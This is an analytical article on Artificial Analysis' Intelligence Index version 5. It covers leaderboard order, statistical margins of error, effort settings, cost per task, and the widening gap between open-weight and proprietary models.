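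The founders say this business is separate from the public rankings. "No one pays to be on the website," Hill-Smith told Latent Space, and Cameron said customers can't pay for better results. Hill-Smith argued that the company's work would be pointless if it weren't independent. He also said the company had to be careful when building tests with AI companies, but was comfortable doing so "with the right disclosure". The announcement of version 5 does name Cognition as the maker of FrontierCode.

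The commercial argument is somewhat persuasive, because customers would soon stop valuing a ranking they suspected was for sale. It is less persuasive about subtle favouritism, because a company that depends on AI developers for part of its income could please a large client through its choice of tests or weights without changing any results. Publishing the weights helps, because critics can recalculate the ranking. Launch support would also be a problem if it let a client run the private tests on several unreleased versions and pick the highest scorer.

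Outsiders can check some of the private results but not all. Cognition and Zapier run their own tests, and CritPt's developers grade the answers to its questions. For AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which make up 30% of the index, readers depend mainly on Artificial Analysis. Readers can run the public AA-Omniscience sample and compare results. If the sample has 600 questions, like the first public sample, they could measure a model's accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, which would reveal a badly wrong score but not a small bias in favour of one developer.

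## Who leads the ranking, and what a one-point lead means

Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the index for one day before Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it by one point. Twelve days later, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place by a much wider margin. A one-point lead is only weak evidence that a model is better, because the choice of tasks and the weight of a single component can each shift the scores by more than one point.

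### The order since October

On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon the next day, and Artificial Analysis gave it 59. Google had last led in April, when Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology and business site Huxiu.

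Google planned to open Carbon, the new leader, to a small number of cybersecurity organisations that week and then to trusted partners, but gave no date for anyone else. Claude Opus 5.5 was therefore still the highest-ranked model that most customers could use.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists it first with 65 points. The entry is labelled "Default Fallback", so the score probably includes some answers from the model that Anthropic passes flagged questions to. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, which implies that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62.

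| Model | First version 5 score | Mid-November score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 (9 November) | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 (17 November) | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 (28 October) | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 (27 October) | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 (27 October) | 57 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 (17 November) | 57 |

Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 each gained a point after October, probably because Artificial Analysis regraded CritPt for version 5.0.1. The actual gains may have been much smaller than a point, since a change from 58.4 to 58.6 raises a rounded score from 58 to 59.

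In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were still the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, which led on AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf, but those tests make up only 10% of the index, too little to show where the model ranks overall.

Models used to hold first place for longer. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a separate measure that combines many benchmarks, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

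### Where Gemini 4 Carbon gained and lost points

Carbon had the best score on four of the nine tests: HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench-AA. Together they make up 45% of the index. The table compares Carbon with Claude Opus 5.5 on these tests and on AA-Briefcase.

| Test | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Effect on Carbon's lead (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|
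| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 58% | 65% | −0.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 89% | 50% | +1.95 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | at least 63% | 59% | at least +0.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | at least 78% | at most 71% | at least +0.35 |
| HLE-Diamond | at least 68% | 68% | 0 or more |
| AA-Briefcase | 1609 Elo | 1796 Elo | −1.4 |

Carbon's minimum scores are the scores of the models it overtook. The maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench-AA comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 second on that test with 71%. The AA-Briefcase rating for Claude Opus 5.5 is from early December.

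Office work was Carbon's clearest weakness. Under the standard Elo formula, Claude Opus 5.5 should win about 75% of its comparisons with Carbon on AA-Briefcase. Carbon also trailed Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro there, though all three rank below it on the overall index.

Google's models seem to lose more on the presentation of their documents than on the content. In September, Argon met 65% of the rubric criteria, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded, but its presentation rating was only 1308. Carbon raised the presentation rating by 293 points to 1598, still below its rating for analytical quality, which rose by 120 points to 1671.

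Carbon came closer to the lead in coding. In the separate Coding Agent Index, it scored 59 in Google's coding product, Antigravity CLI, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 in Claude Code. On FrontierCode 1.1, part of that index, Carbon scored 51% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56%. Artificial Analysis called the result a marked improvement for Google, whose models had done poorly at this work in the past.

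### A lead that depends on one component

The non-hallucination part of AA-Omniscience has a weight of 5%. It adds 4.45 index points to Carbon's score and 2.5 to Claude Opus 5.5's. This difference of 1.95 points is nearly twice Carbon's published lead, so without this component Claude Opus 5.5 would probably have been about a point ahead.

Rounding makes the size of that reversal uncertain. Scores of 59 and 58 are consistent with a true lead of anywhere from almost nothing to almost 2 points. Removing the component would put Claude Opus 5.5 ahead by nearly 2 points if Carbon's true lead was 0.1, but would leave the two models almost level if it was 1.9.

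The component is worth keeping. A company that uses a model to answer factual questions may care enough about invented answers to give the component more than its 5% weight, which would increase Carbon's lead. The order of these two models depends on how much the user values caution.

The same component affects second place. GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not get right, so it earns only about 2 of the component's 5 points. If it had declined to answer as readily as Carbon without losing any correct answers, it would have gained 2.4 points and almost matched Claude Fable 5.2's score.

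### How much the choice of tasks matters

A score also depends on which tasks the test's makers happened to choose. The 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science are a small sample of the research workflows that scientists could have contributed. With 70 other tasks of the same general difficulty, the same model would get a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference:

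SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For a model that scores 60% on 70 tasks, this is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 70) = 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points. If the test has a 15% weight in the index, that equals 0.9 index points.

The next table applies the formula to the best launch score on each test. For AA-Omniscience, it uses the results of Claude Opus 5.5, which led that test at launch. The non-hallucination row covers only the roughly 1,050 questions that the model did not answer correctly.

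| Test | Tasks | Score | Standard error (percentage points) | Effect on the index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 63% | 5.8 | 0.87 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 72% | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 46% | 4.3 | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 67% | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 33% | 4.7 | 0.24 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 3,000 | 65% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
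| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 78% | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 1,050 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.08 |

Good luck on one test can offset bad luck on another, so the combined standard error is smaller than the sum of the last column. Squaring the values in that column, adding them and taking the square root gives about 1.5 index points. The first four tests in the table make up half of the index but account for about 95% of the combined variance (the square of the standard error). These four tests have only 308 tasks in total.

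This estimate is somewhat high, because the formula treats each task as a single attempt that either passes or fails. Artificial Analysis repeats the tasks in all four of these tests, and FrontierCode gives partial credit. If every attempt were independent, three attempts at each of 70 tasks would be as informative as one attempt at each of 210, and the combined error would fall to about 0.8 points. But a model tends to solve the same tasks each time, so the true figure is between 0.8 and 1.5.

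The calculation leaves out AA-Briefcase because it has no percentage score. Its 91 tasks come from only four projects, and tasks in the same project share files and subject matter. A model that suits one project could do well on all of that project's tasks, so the test may be less precise than one with 91 unrelated tasks.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If two models had each taken a different set of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their index scores would be about 2.1 points. But every model takes the same tasks, and an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. Only the tasks on which the two models get different results affect the gap between them. For a pass-or-fail test with one attempt per task, the formula is:

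SE of the difference = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Here b is the share of tasks that only the first model solves, and c is the share that only the second solves.

On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. If their successes were unrelated, GPT-6 Astra alone would solve about 26% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 alone about 22%, and the standard error of the 4-point gap would be 8.2 percentage points. But two leading models probably solve many of the same tasks. If GPT-6 Astra alone solved 10% and Claude Opus 5.5 alone solved 6%, the standard error of the same 4-point gap would be only 4.8 points.

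If results overlapped this much on every test, the standard error of a difference in index scores would fall from 2.1 to about 1.2 points, still larger than a one-point lead. With no other reason to favour either model, the model that leads by one point would have about a four-in-five chance of being better at this kind of work.

By the usual 95% standard, a convincing lead is at least about 2.4 points, or about 4 points if the models' results were unrelated. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 3 points, which is between the two thresholds, and Gemini 4 Carbon by 5 points, which is above both.

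None of these figures covers the choice of tests, which can matter more than the choice of tasks. Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 in September under version 4.3, but GPT-6 Astra leads by 7 points under version 5 at the same effort settings. About 2.4 of those points come from FrontierCode, where GPT-6 Astra scored 42% and Argon scored 25.7%.

### The margins that Artificial Analysis publishes

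The announcements of version 5, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 give index scores as whole numbers without a margin of error. Hill-Smith's one-point margin is for an earlier version of the index. It is also narrower than the margins estimated here, possibly because repeating the tests reduces the effect of luck in individual runs but doesn't show how a model would do on other tasks.

Artificial Analysis publishes intervals for some of its Elo ratings. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 on AA-Briefcase is equivalent to less than 0.1 index points either way. An interval this narrow probably reflects the large number of comparisons and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of 91 tasks.

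Another example is AA-3D, a test outside the index in which models build interactive 3D scenes and people judge the results. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports 95% intervals of 1246 to 1297 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 1176 to 1232 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The intervals don't overlap, so we can be fairly confident that Claude Fable 5.2 is better at these tasks.

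A combined index can have published margins too. Epoch AI lists a lower and an upper bound for each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Whether other rankings agree

Other measures from 2026 also put Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at or near the top, but differ on which is better. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it. Epoch AI also gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models fully met that standard on any task.

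GPT-6.2 Astra also leads two other Artificial Analysis tests, AA-3D and AA-Robotics. AA-Robotics is an early test of how well language models plan and act in the physical world.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 65 | about 62 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | roughly the same |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | 82% | 65% |
| AA-3D | 1271 | 1318 |
| AA-Robotics v0.1 | 75 | 79 |

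The tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index is compatible with the 3-point gap on the Intelligence Index, given the uncertainty in both. The gap on Epoch AI's own tasks is much wider, but those tasks reflect the needs of one research organisation.

A new version of a model can also score higher on the Intelligence Index without improving at a particular job. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that index but no higher on the Coding Agent Index. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the Intelligence Index but lost 3 on the Coding Agent Index, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions about code.

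Carbon scored 9 points more than Argon on the Intelligence Index. In tests by Vals AI, an independent evaluation company, it ranked first in legal research, but its accuracy on financial tasks fell from 67.66% to 67.16%, Huxiu reports. The index hardly measures whether a model can trace connections through very long texts. On GraphWalks, which tests this with up to a million tokens, Carbon scored 96.2%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

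Even a clear lead in the index may make little difference in everyday use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that for most purposes Claude Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, which it beats by 6 index points. He recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks, which are common in the index.

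## How effort settings and cost change the comparison

Each entry in the ranking is a model at one effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before and while it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points at max effort. At low effort it scored 35, one point below Anthropic's lower-tier Claude Haiku 5.5 at max effort. Artificial Analysis puts the cost of Claude Opus 5.5 at $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at max.

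### One model, several scores

The changelog on Artificial Analysis' home page can list one model several times. On 26 October it listed six entries for GPT-6.1 Terra: one without reasoning and five with effort settings from low to max. Gemini 4 Carbon's score at high effort appeared on 28 October, and its scores at medium and low effort followed in early November.

The table gives version 5 results from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. "Xhigh" is the effort setting between high and max.

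| Effort | GPT-6 Astra: score | GPT-6 Astra: output tokens for the whole index | GPT-6 Astra: minutes per task | Claude Fable 5.1: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 38 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 43 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 47 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 50 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 49 |

GPT-6 Astra gains 9 points between low and medium effort but only 2 between xhigh and max, although the time per task doubles in that last step. The default is medium, so customers who don't change the setting use a model that scores 52 rather than the 57 in the launch ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 scored one point lower at max than at xhigh, even though max costs $13.04 per task, compared with $10.85 for xhigh. That difference is too small to show that the extra reasoning did harm, but there was no measurable benefit.

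Artificial Analysis estimates the minutes by dividing the number of output tokens by the model's output speed. The estimate leaves out the time programs take to run during an agentic task.

At low effort, the order of the leaders changes. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 points and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 38, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol score about 35 each. Developers define their own effort settings, so "low" does not mean the same amount of work for every model. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $4.47 per task at low effort, more than four times as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing models at a similar cost is fairer than comparing them at settings with the same name.

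### Why effort may matter more in version 5

The gap between a model's scores at low and max effort is wider in version 5 than in version 4.3. It grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis reports the change without explaining it.

One likely reason is the larger share of long agentic tasks, though this is an inference. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of such tasks. If more reasoning raises its accuracy on each step to 98%, it will finish 67%. On a one-step question, the same improvement would add 3 percentage points instead of 31. A model at a higher setting may also test its own work more often, which helps most when the work can be run.

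The two new agentic tests, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, make up 30% of the index. They could account for the whole 10-point increase for GPT-6.1 Sol only if the gap between its scores at low and max effort were about 33 percentage points wider on them than on the material they replaced. That is possible, since the model scores 58% on Terminal-Bench-Science at max effort, but it seems unlikely.

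The revised CritPt probably contributed too. Faults in the original problems limited scores at every effort setting, so scores could differ less between settings. Comparing each test's scores at low and max effort would show which explanation matters more.

### How Artificial Analysis computes cost per task

Cost per task is the average price in US dollars of the model calls needed for one index task. In June, when Artificial Analysis introduced the figure, it described a simple division of the total cost by the number of tasks. The Artificial Analysis definition now includes the weights of the tests:

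Cost per task = w₁ × C₁ / n₁ + w₂ × C₂ / n₂ + … + w₉ × C₉ / n₉

Here w is a test's weight in the index, C is the cost of the model's tokens on that test, and n is the number of tasks. The weights greatly raise the cost per task, because short factual questions are numerous and cheap. A full run of version 4.3.2 with Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort cost $8,708, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The published cost per task was $5.98, but a plain average over all tasks would have been below $1.07, because AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam alone had more than 8,000 questions in that version.

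Artificial Analysis calculates C by multiplying the token counts each provider reports by that provider's prices. Output tokens, which include the model's reasoning, cost the most. Input tokens cost less, and those the provider has recently processed and cached cost even less.

Cached tokens matter most in agentic work because the model rereads the record of its work at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. By the end it has read about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 were new. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives Opus 5.5's prices per million tokens as $4 for ordinary input, $5 for writing to the cache and $0.20 for reading from it. At those prices, the agent's input would cost about $20 without a cache and about $1.50 with one.

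Even with this discount, input seems to account for most of the cost. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort produces 173,000 output tokens per task. At $20 per million, those tokens cost $3.46, about a third of the $10.04 total, assuming the token and cost figures are weighted the same way.

The share of input that comes from the cache varies with the provider's traffic and systems, so Artificial Analysis uses regular measurements of each model's typical share instead of the share on the day of the test.

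The company says its costs for GDP.pdf exclude the AI judge, document preparation and text recognition. The general definition of cost counts only the tested model's tokens, so costs for the other tests presumably also exclude judges and the rent for the computers that agents work on.

Cost figures from different versions of the index are not comparable. At the same setting, Claude Opus 5.5 went from $5.98 per task under version 4.3.2 to $10.04 under version 5. A single long test can add a lot to the average. Claude Opus 5 at max effort cost $17.79 per AA-Briefcase task in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). At a weight of 15%, AA-Briefcase alone would add $2.67 to the model's average cost per task. That is more than the $2.34 average for the whole index that Artificial Analysis gave for the model on 1 September, when the index did not yet include AA-Briefcase.

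### What the leading models cost

The next table combines launch results with later ones. The figure for GPT-6.2 Sol is an estimate based on Artificial Analysis' statement that the model costs about 15% as much per task as GPT-6 Astra.

| Model (effort) | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 49 | $13.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 |
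| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | $7.76 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 | $7.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (max) | – | $0.96 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | about $0.94 |

Token prices alone are a misleading guide to these costs. GPT-6 Astra's output tokens cost $50 per million, two and a half times as much as Claude Opus 5.5's, but it costs less per task because it uses far fewer tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol's prices for ordinary input, cached input and output are half those of Claude Opus 5.5, but it costs an eighth as much per task, so it must use roughly a quarter as many tokens.

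The same arithmetic explains why Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per task as its predecessor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input and $40 for output, down from $10 and $50, and the price of cached input also fell by a fifth. To cost twice as much at these lower prices, the model must use about two and a half times as many tokens per task. Artificial Analysis reports that it processed 28.3 billion input tokens over a full run of the index. These would cost about $226,000 at the ordinary price and less than $6,000 if all of them came from the cache.

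The figures for Google's models use standard prices, although Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at a 50% discount with no confirmed end date. If the discount applies to every kind of token, customers with access pay about $3.88 per task, which is less than GPT-6 Astra costs.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model costs 40% less to run than Claude Opus 5 on typical workloads. That may be true of ordinary use, but the effort setting can affect cost far more, since moving from low to max makes the index ten times as expensive to run.

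Open-weight models can be much cheaper because several companies may offer the same model. Willison (2026) listed the 31 July edition of DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, and thought it might be the best value available. At that price, the 173,000 output tokens that Claude Opus 5.5 uses per task would cost about 5 cents. For models with several providers, Artificial Analysis may use the median price. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays for hardware and staff, among other things, which the cost figure does not include.

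### What an extra dollar buys

At launch, a customer who switched from GPT-6.1 Sol to Claude Opus 5.5, both at max effort, gained 3 points and paid $8.77 more per task:

(58 − 55) / ($10.04 − $1.27) = 0.34 points per extra dollar

The scores are rounded, so the true gain could be from 2 to 4 points, or 0.23 to 0.46 points per dollar. Going from low to max effort on Claude Opus 5.5 gains more per dollar, with 23 points for $9.06, or 2.5 points per dollar. But low effort is a poor starting point, because GPT-6.1 Sol at max scores 20 points higher for 29 cents more.

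A chart of score against cost makes such cases easy to find. An entry is on the Pareto frontier if no other entry scores at least as high for less money or higher for the same money. Someone who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose an entry off the frontier.

In July, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that no effort setting of GPT-5.6 Terra was on the frontier of intelligence against cost. For each one, some setting of Sol or Luna either scored higher at no extra cost or scored as high for less.

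By mid-November, most of the models on the frontier were OpenAI's, and the rest were Anthropic's and Meta's. GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra's score at a fraction of its cost. Claude Fable 5.2 was on the frontier at max effort because nothing else scored as high, but its 5-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 60 points by then, cost almost $19 per task. The trade publication LeMagIT, in *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), judged the model worthwhile only at high effort and less efficient at medium and low.

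The frontier for one kind of work can differ from the frontier for the index. According to OpenAI's figures in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. On the full index, the two models are about 5 points apart.

### The cost of work that succeeds

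Cost per task includes failed attempts, so it is lower than the cost of a finished piece of work. If a model gets one attempt at each task in a batch, the cost of each success is:

Cost per success = c / p

Here c is the cost of an attempt and p is the share of attempts that succeed. The index score can't be used as p, because it also includes converted ratings and partial credit. A pass-or-fail test such as Terminal-Bench-Science gives a usable rate, which is 58% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for Claude Opus 5.5. If we take the index-wide cost per task as a rough value for c, a success costs $2 with GPT-6.1 Sol, $10 with GPT-6 Astra and $17 with Claude Opus 5.5. The real figures are probably higher, since an attempt on this test can run to 1,000 steps.

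Someone also has to find out which attempts succeeded. If checking one attempt costs v, the cost per success becomes (c + v) / p:

| Cost of checking one attempt | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2 | $10 | $17 |
| $50 | $88 | $89 | $102 |
| $100 | $175 | $169 | $187 |

A scientist's time can easily cost $50 per check, which shrinks the eightfold cost difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to about 15%. Above roughly $56 per check, GPT-6 Astra becomes cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol because fewer of its attempts waste the checker's time. This result depends on a gap of 5 percentage points on 70 tasks, which could be partly luck.

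Retrying the failures would usually cost more per success than the first round, because a model tends to fail the same tasks again. If nobody checks the work, the damage from wrong results replaces the cost of checking. If each undetected failure costs $200 to fix, a success costs about $147 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $127 with GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much to run.

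## Why the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12

Under version 4.3 of the index, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Under version 5 the same two models were 12 points apart, so the new selection of tests produced the whole increase. Most of the increase comes from two tests that were new to the index and two that had new editions. Two of these four are public, so privacy alone can't explain the wider gap.

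### What the three figures compare

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed the leading scores on 23 October, four days before version 5 came out. The table shows them beside the version 5 scores.

| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 49 | −4 |
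| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |

The gap grew because Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 9 points while Claude Opus 5.5 kept its score. The new tests also spread out the three proprietary models that had all scored 53.

The third figure, 26 points, covers only models that anyone could download on 27 October. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3 led that group, each scoring 32. Moonshot had promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but not yet released them, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page still labelled it proprietary. The 3-point figure also relies on this unreleased model, so it is comparable with the 12-point figure but not with the 26-point one.

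Because the scores are rounded, the true gap was between 2 and 4 points under version 4.3 and between 11 and 13 under version 5, so it grew by 7 to 11 points.

### The gap since the weights came out

As promised, Moonshot published the weights on 4 November on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day. The 26-point figure was therefore out of date after eight days.

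The gap then widened again, this time because the leaders improved. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on 9 November. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 46 to 47 in early December. That is 18 or 19 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 and about 15 or 16 behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which is in second place. The article gives a gap of 11 to 12 points, but that figure fits October's leaders.

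### Where the 12 points come from

Each test's contribution to Claude Opus 5.5's lead is the difference in scores multiplied by the test's weight. The AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf scores come from *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Artificial Analysis measured them before version 5, which did not change either test.

| Test | Access | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the gap (index points) |
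|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 59% | 34% | +3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | Public | 68% | 37% | +3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 46% | 25.5% | +3.1 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Private | 61% | 45% | +1.6 |
| AA-Briefcase | Private | 1796 Elo | 1609 to 1729 Elo | +0.5 to +1.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Private | 70% | 73% | −0.15 |
| GDP.pdf | Public | 26% | 31% | −0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | at most 64.1% | 67.2% | −0.3 or lower |

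The first four tests add up to about 11.5 points. The range for AA-Briefcase is based on the models ranked just above and below Kimi K3.1 Pro. AA-Omniscience is left out because no version 1.1 score is available for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its net effect must be small, since the other rows add up to about 12 points.

Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, both public, account for 6.85 points, more than half of the gap. If Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to its maximum on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the four public tests together contribute about 6.3 points and the five private ones about 5.7. Because the private tests carry 60% of the weight, the average gap on them would then be smaller than on the public tests.

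Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and beats Claude Opus 5.5 on two of the three office-work tests. A company that wants a model for terminal work or business software would not find it 12 points worse.

### What changed between the versions

Five parts of the index explain the increase:

| Part of the index | Effect on the gap, version 4.3 | Effect on the gap, version 5 | Change |
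|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | – | +3.75 | +3.75 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | – | +3.1 | +3.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, then HLE-Diamond | +0.9 | +3.1 | +2.2 |
| CritPt, then the hard subset of v2 | +0.7 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| GDP.pdf (weight cut from 10% to 5%) | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | +1.1 | +11.3 | +10.2 |

The total is about a point more than the gap's 9-point growth. Rounding could explain the difference, or Claude Opus 5.5 may have had a small lead on the material that Artificial Analysis removed.

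One possible explanation for the wider gap is that Artificial Analysis dropped the tests on which open-weight models did well. Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, with 1846 Elo against 1866. Removing that test widens the gap between them only if they are further apart on the tests that take over its weight. Artificial Analysis may also have had another reason for dropping SciCode, which it had marked "under review" in October.

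If the 30% of the weight given to FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science had gone to tests on which the two models were level, the gap would have been about 5 points instead of 12. Removing tests freed up weight for new ones, and most of the growth in the gap came from the choice of replacements.

### Did the new tests expose overfitting?

杨 argued that version 5 had removed the points developers gained by optimising for public questions. If the simplest form of this argument were right, open-weight models would do worst on private tests, but Kimi K3.1 Pro does not.

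Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 ranked second on AA-Briefcase, whose projects are private, with a rating of 1543. Claude Fable 5 scored 1574 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1501. Kimi K3 met 51% of the rubric criteria, compared with 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its main weakness was presentation.

A stronger version of the argument is that a developer may tune a model to the tests everyone currently reports, whether they are private or public. The model would then do worse on a new test, even one with public questions. That would fit the results, since almost the whole gap comes from tests that were new or revised in October.

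The results for Humanity's Last Exam are the most suspicious. On the original exam, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 52%. On HLE-Diamond, a cleaned selection from the same exam, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 7 percentage points higher and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15 points lower. Removing faulty questions should raise the score of a model that works out its answers but lower the score of one that memorised the published answers, because memorisation earns credit even when the published answer is wrong.

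One innocent explanation is that HLE-Diamond includes 272 picture questions, a type the index previously left out. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had kept its 52% on the text questions and failed every picture question, it would have scored 38%, almost exactly its actual result. The model accepts images, so it probably gets some of those questions right, but weak results on them could explain much of the fall. It may also do badly on the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond.

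The improvement from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro was uneven. Franzen lists the results from Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (first version) | 23% | 25% |
| SciCode | 59% | 61% |

The new model is the old one with much more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. Moonshot says on its Kimi site that it used reinforcement learning in hundreds of domains. Such training should help most with tasks that a program can check and least with facts the model never learned. Legitimate training on checkable tasks would explain the pattern in the table as well as tuning to particular tests would.

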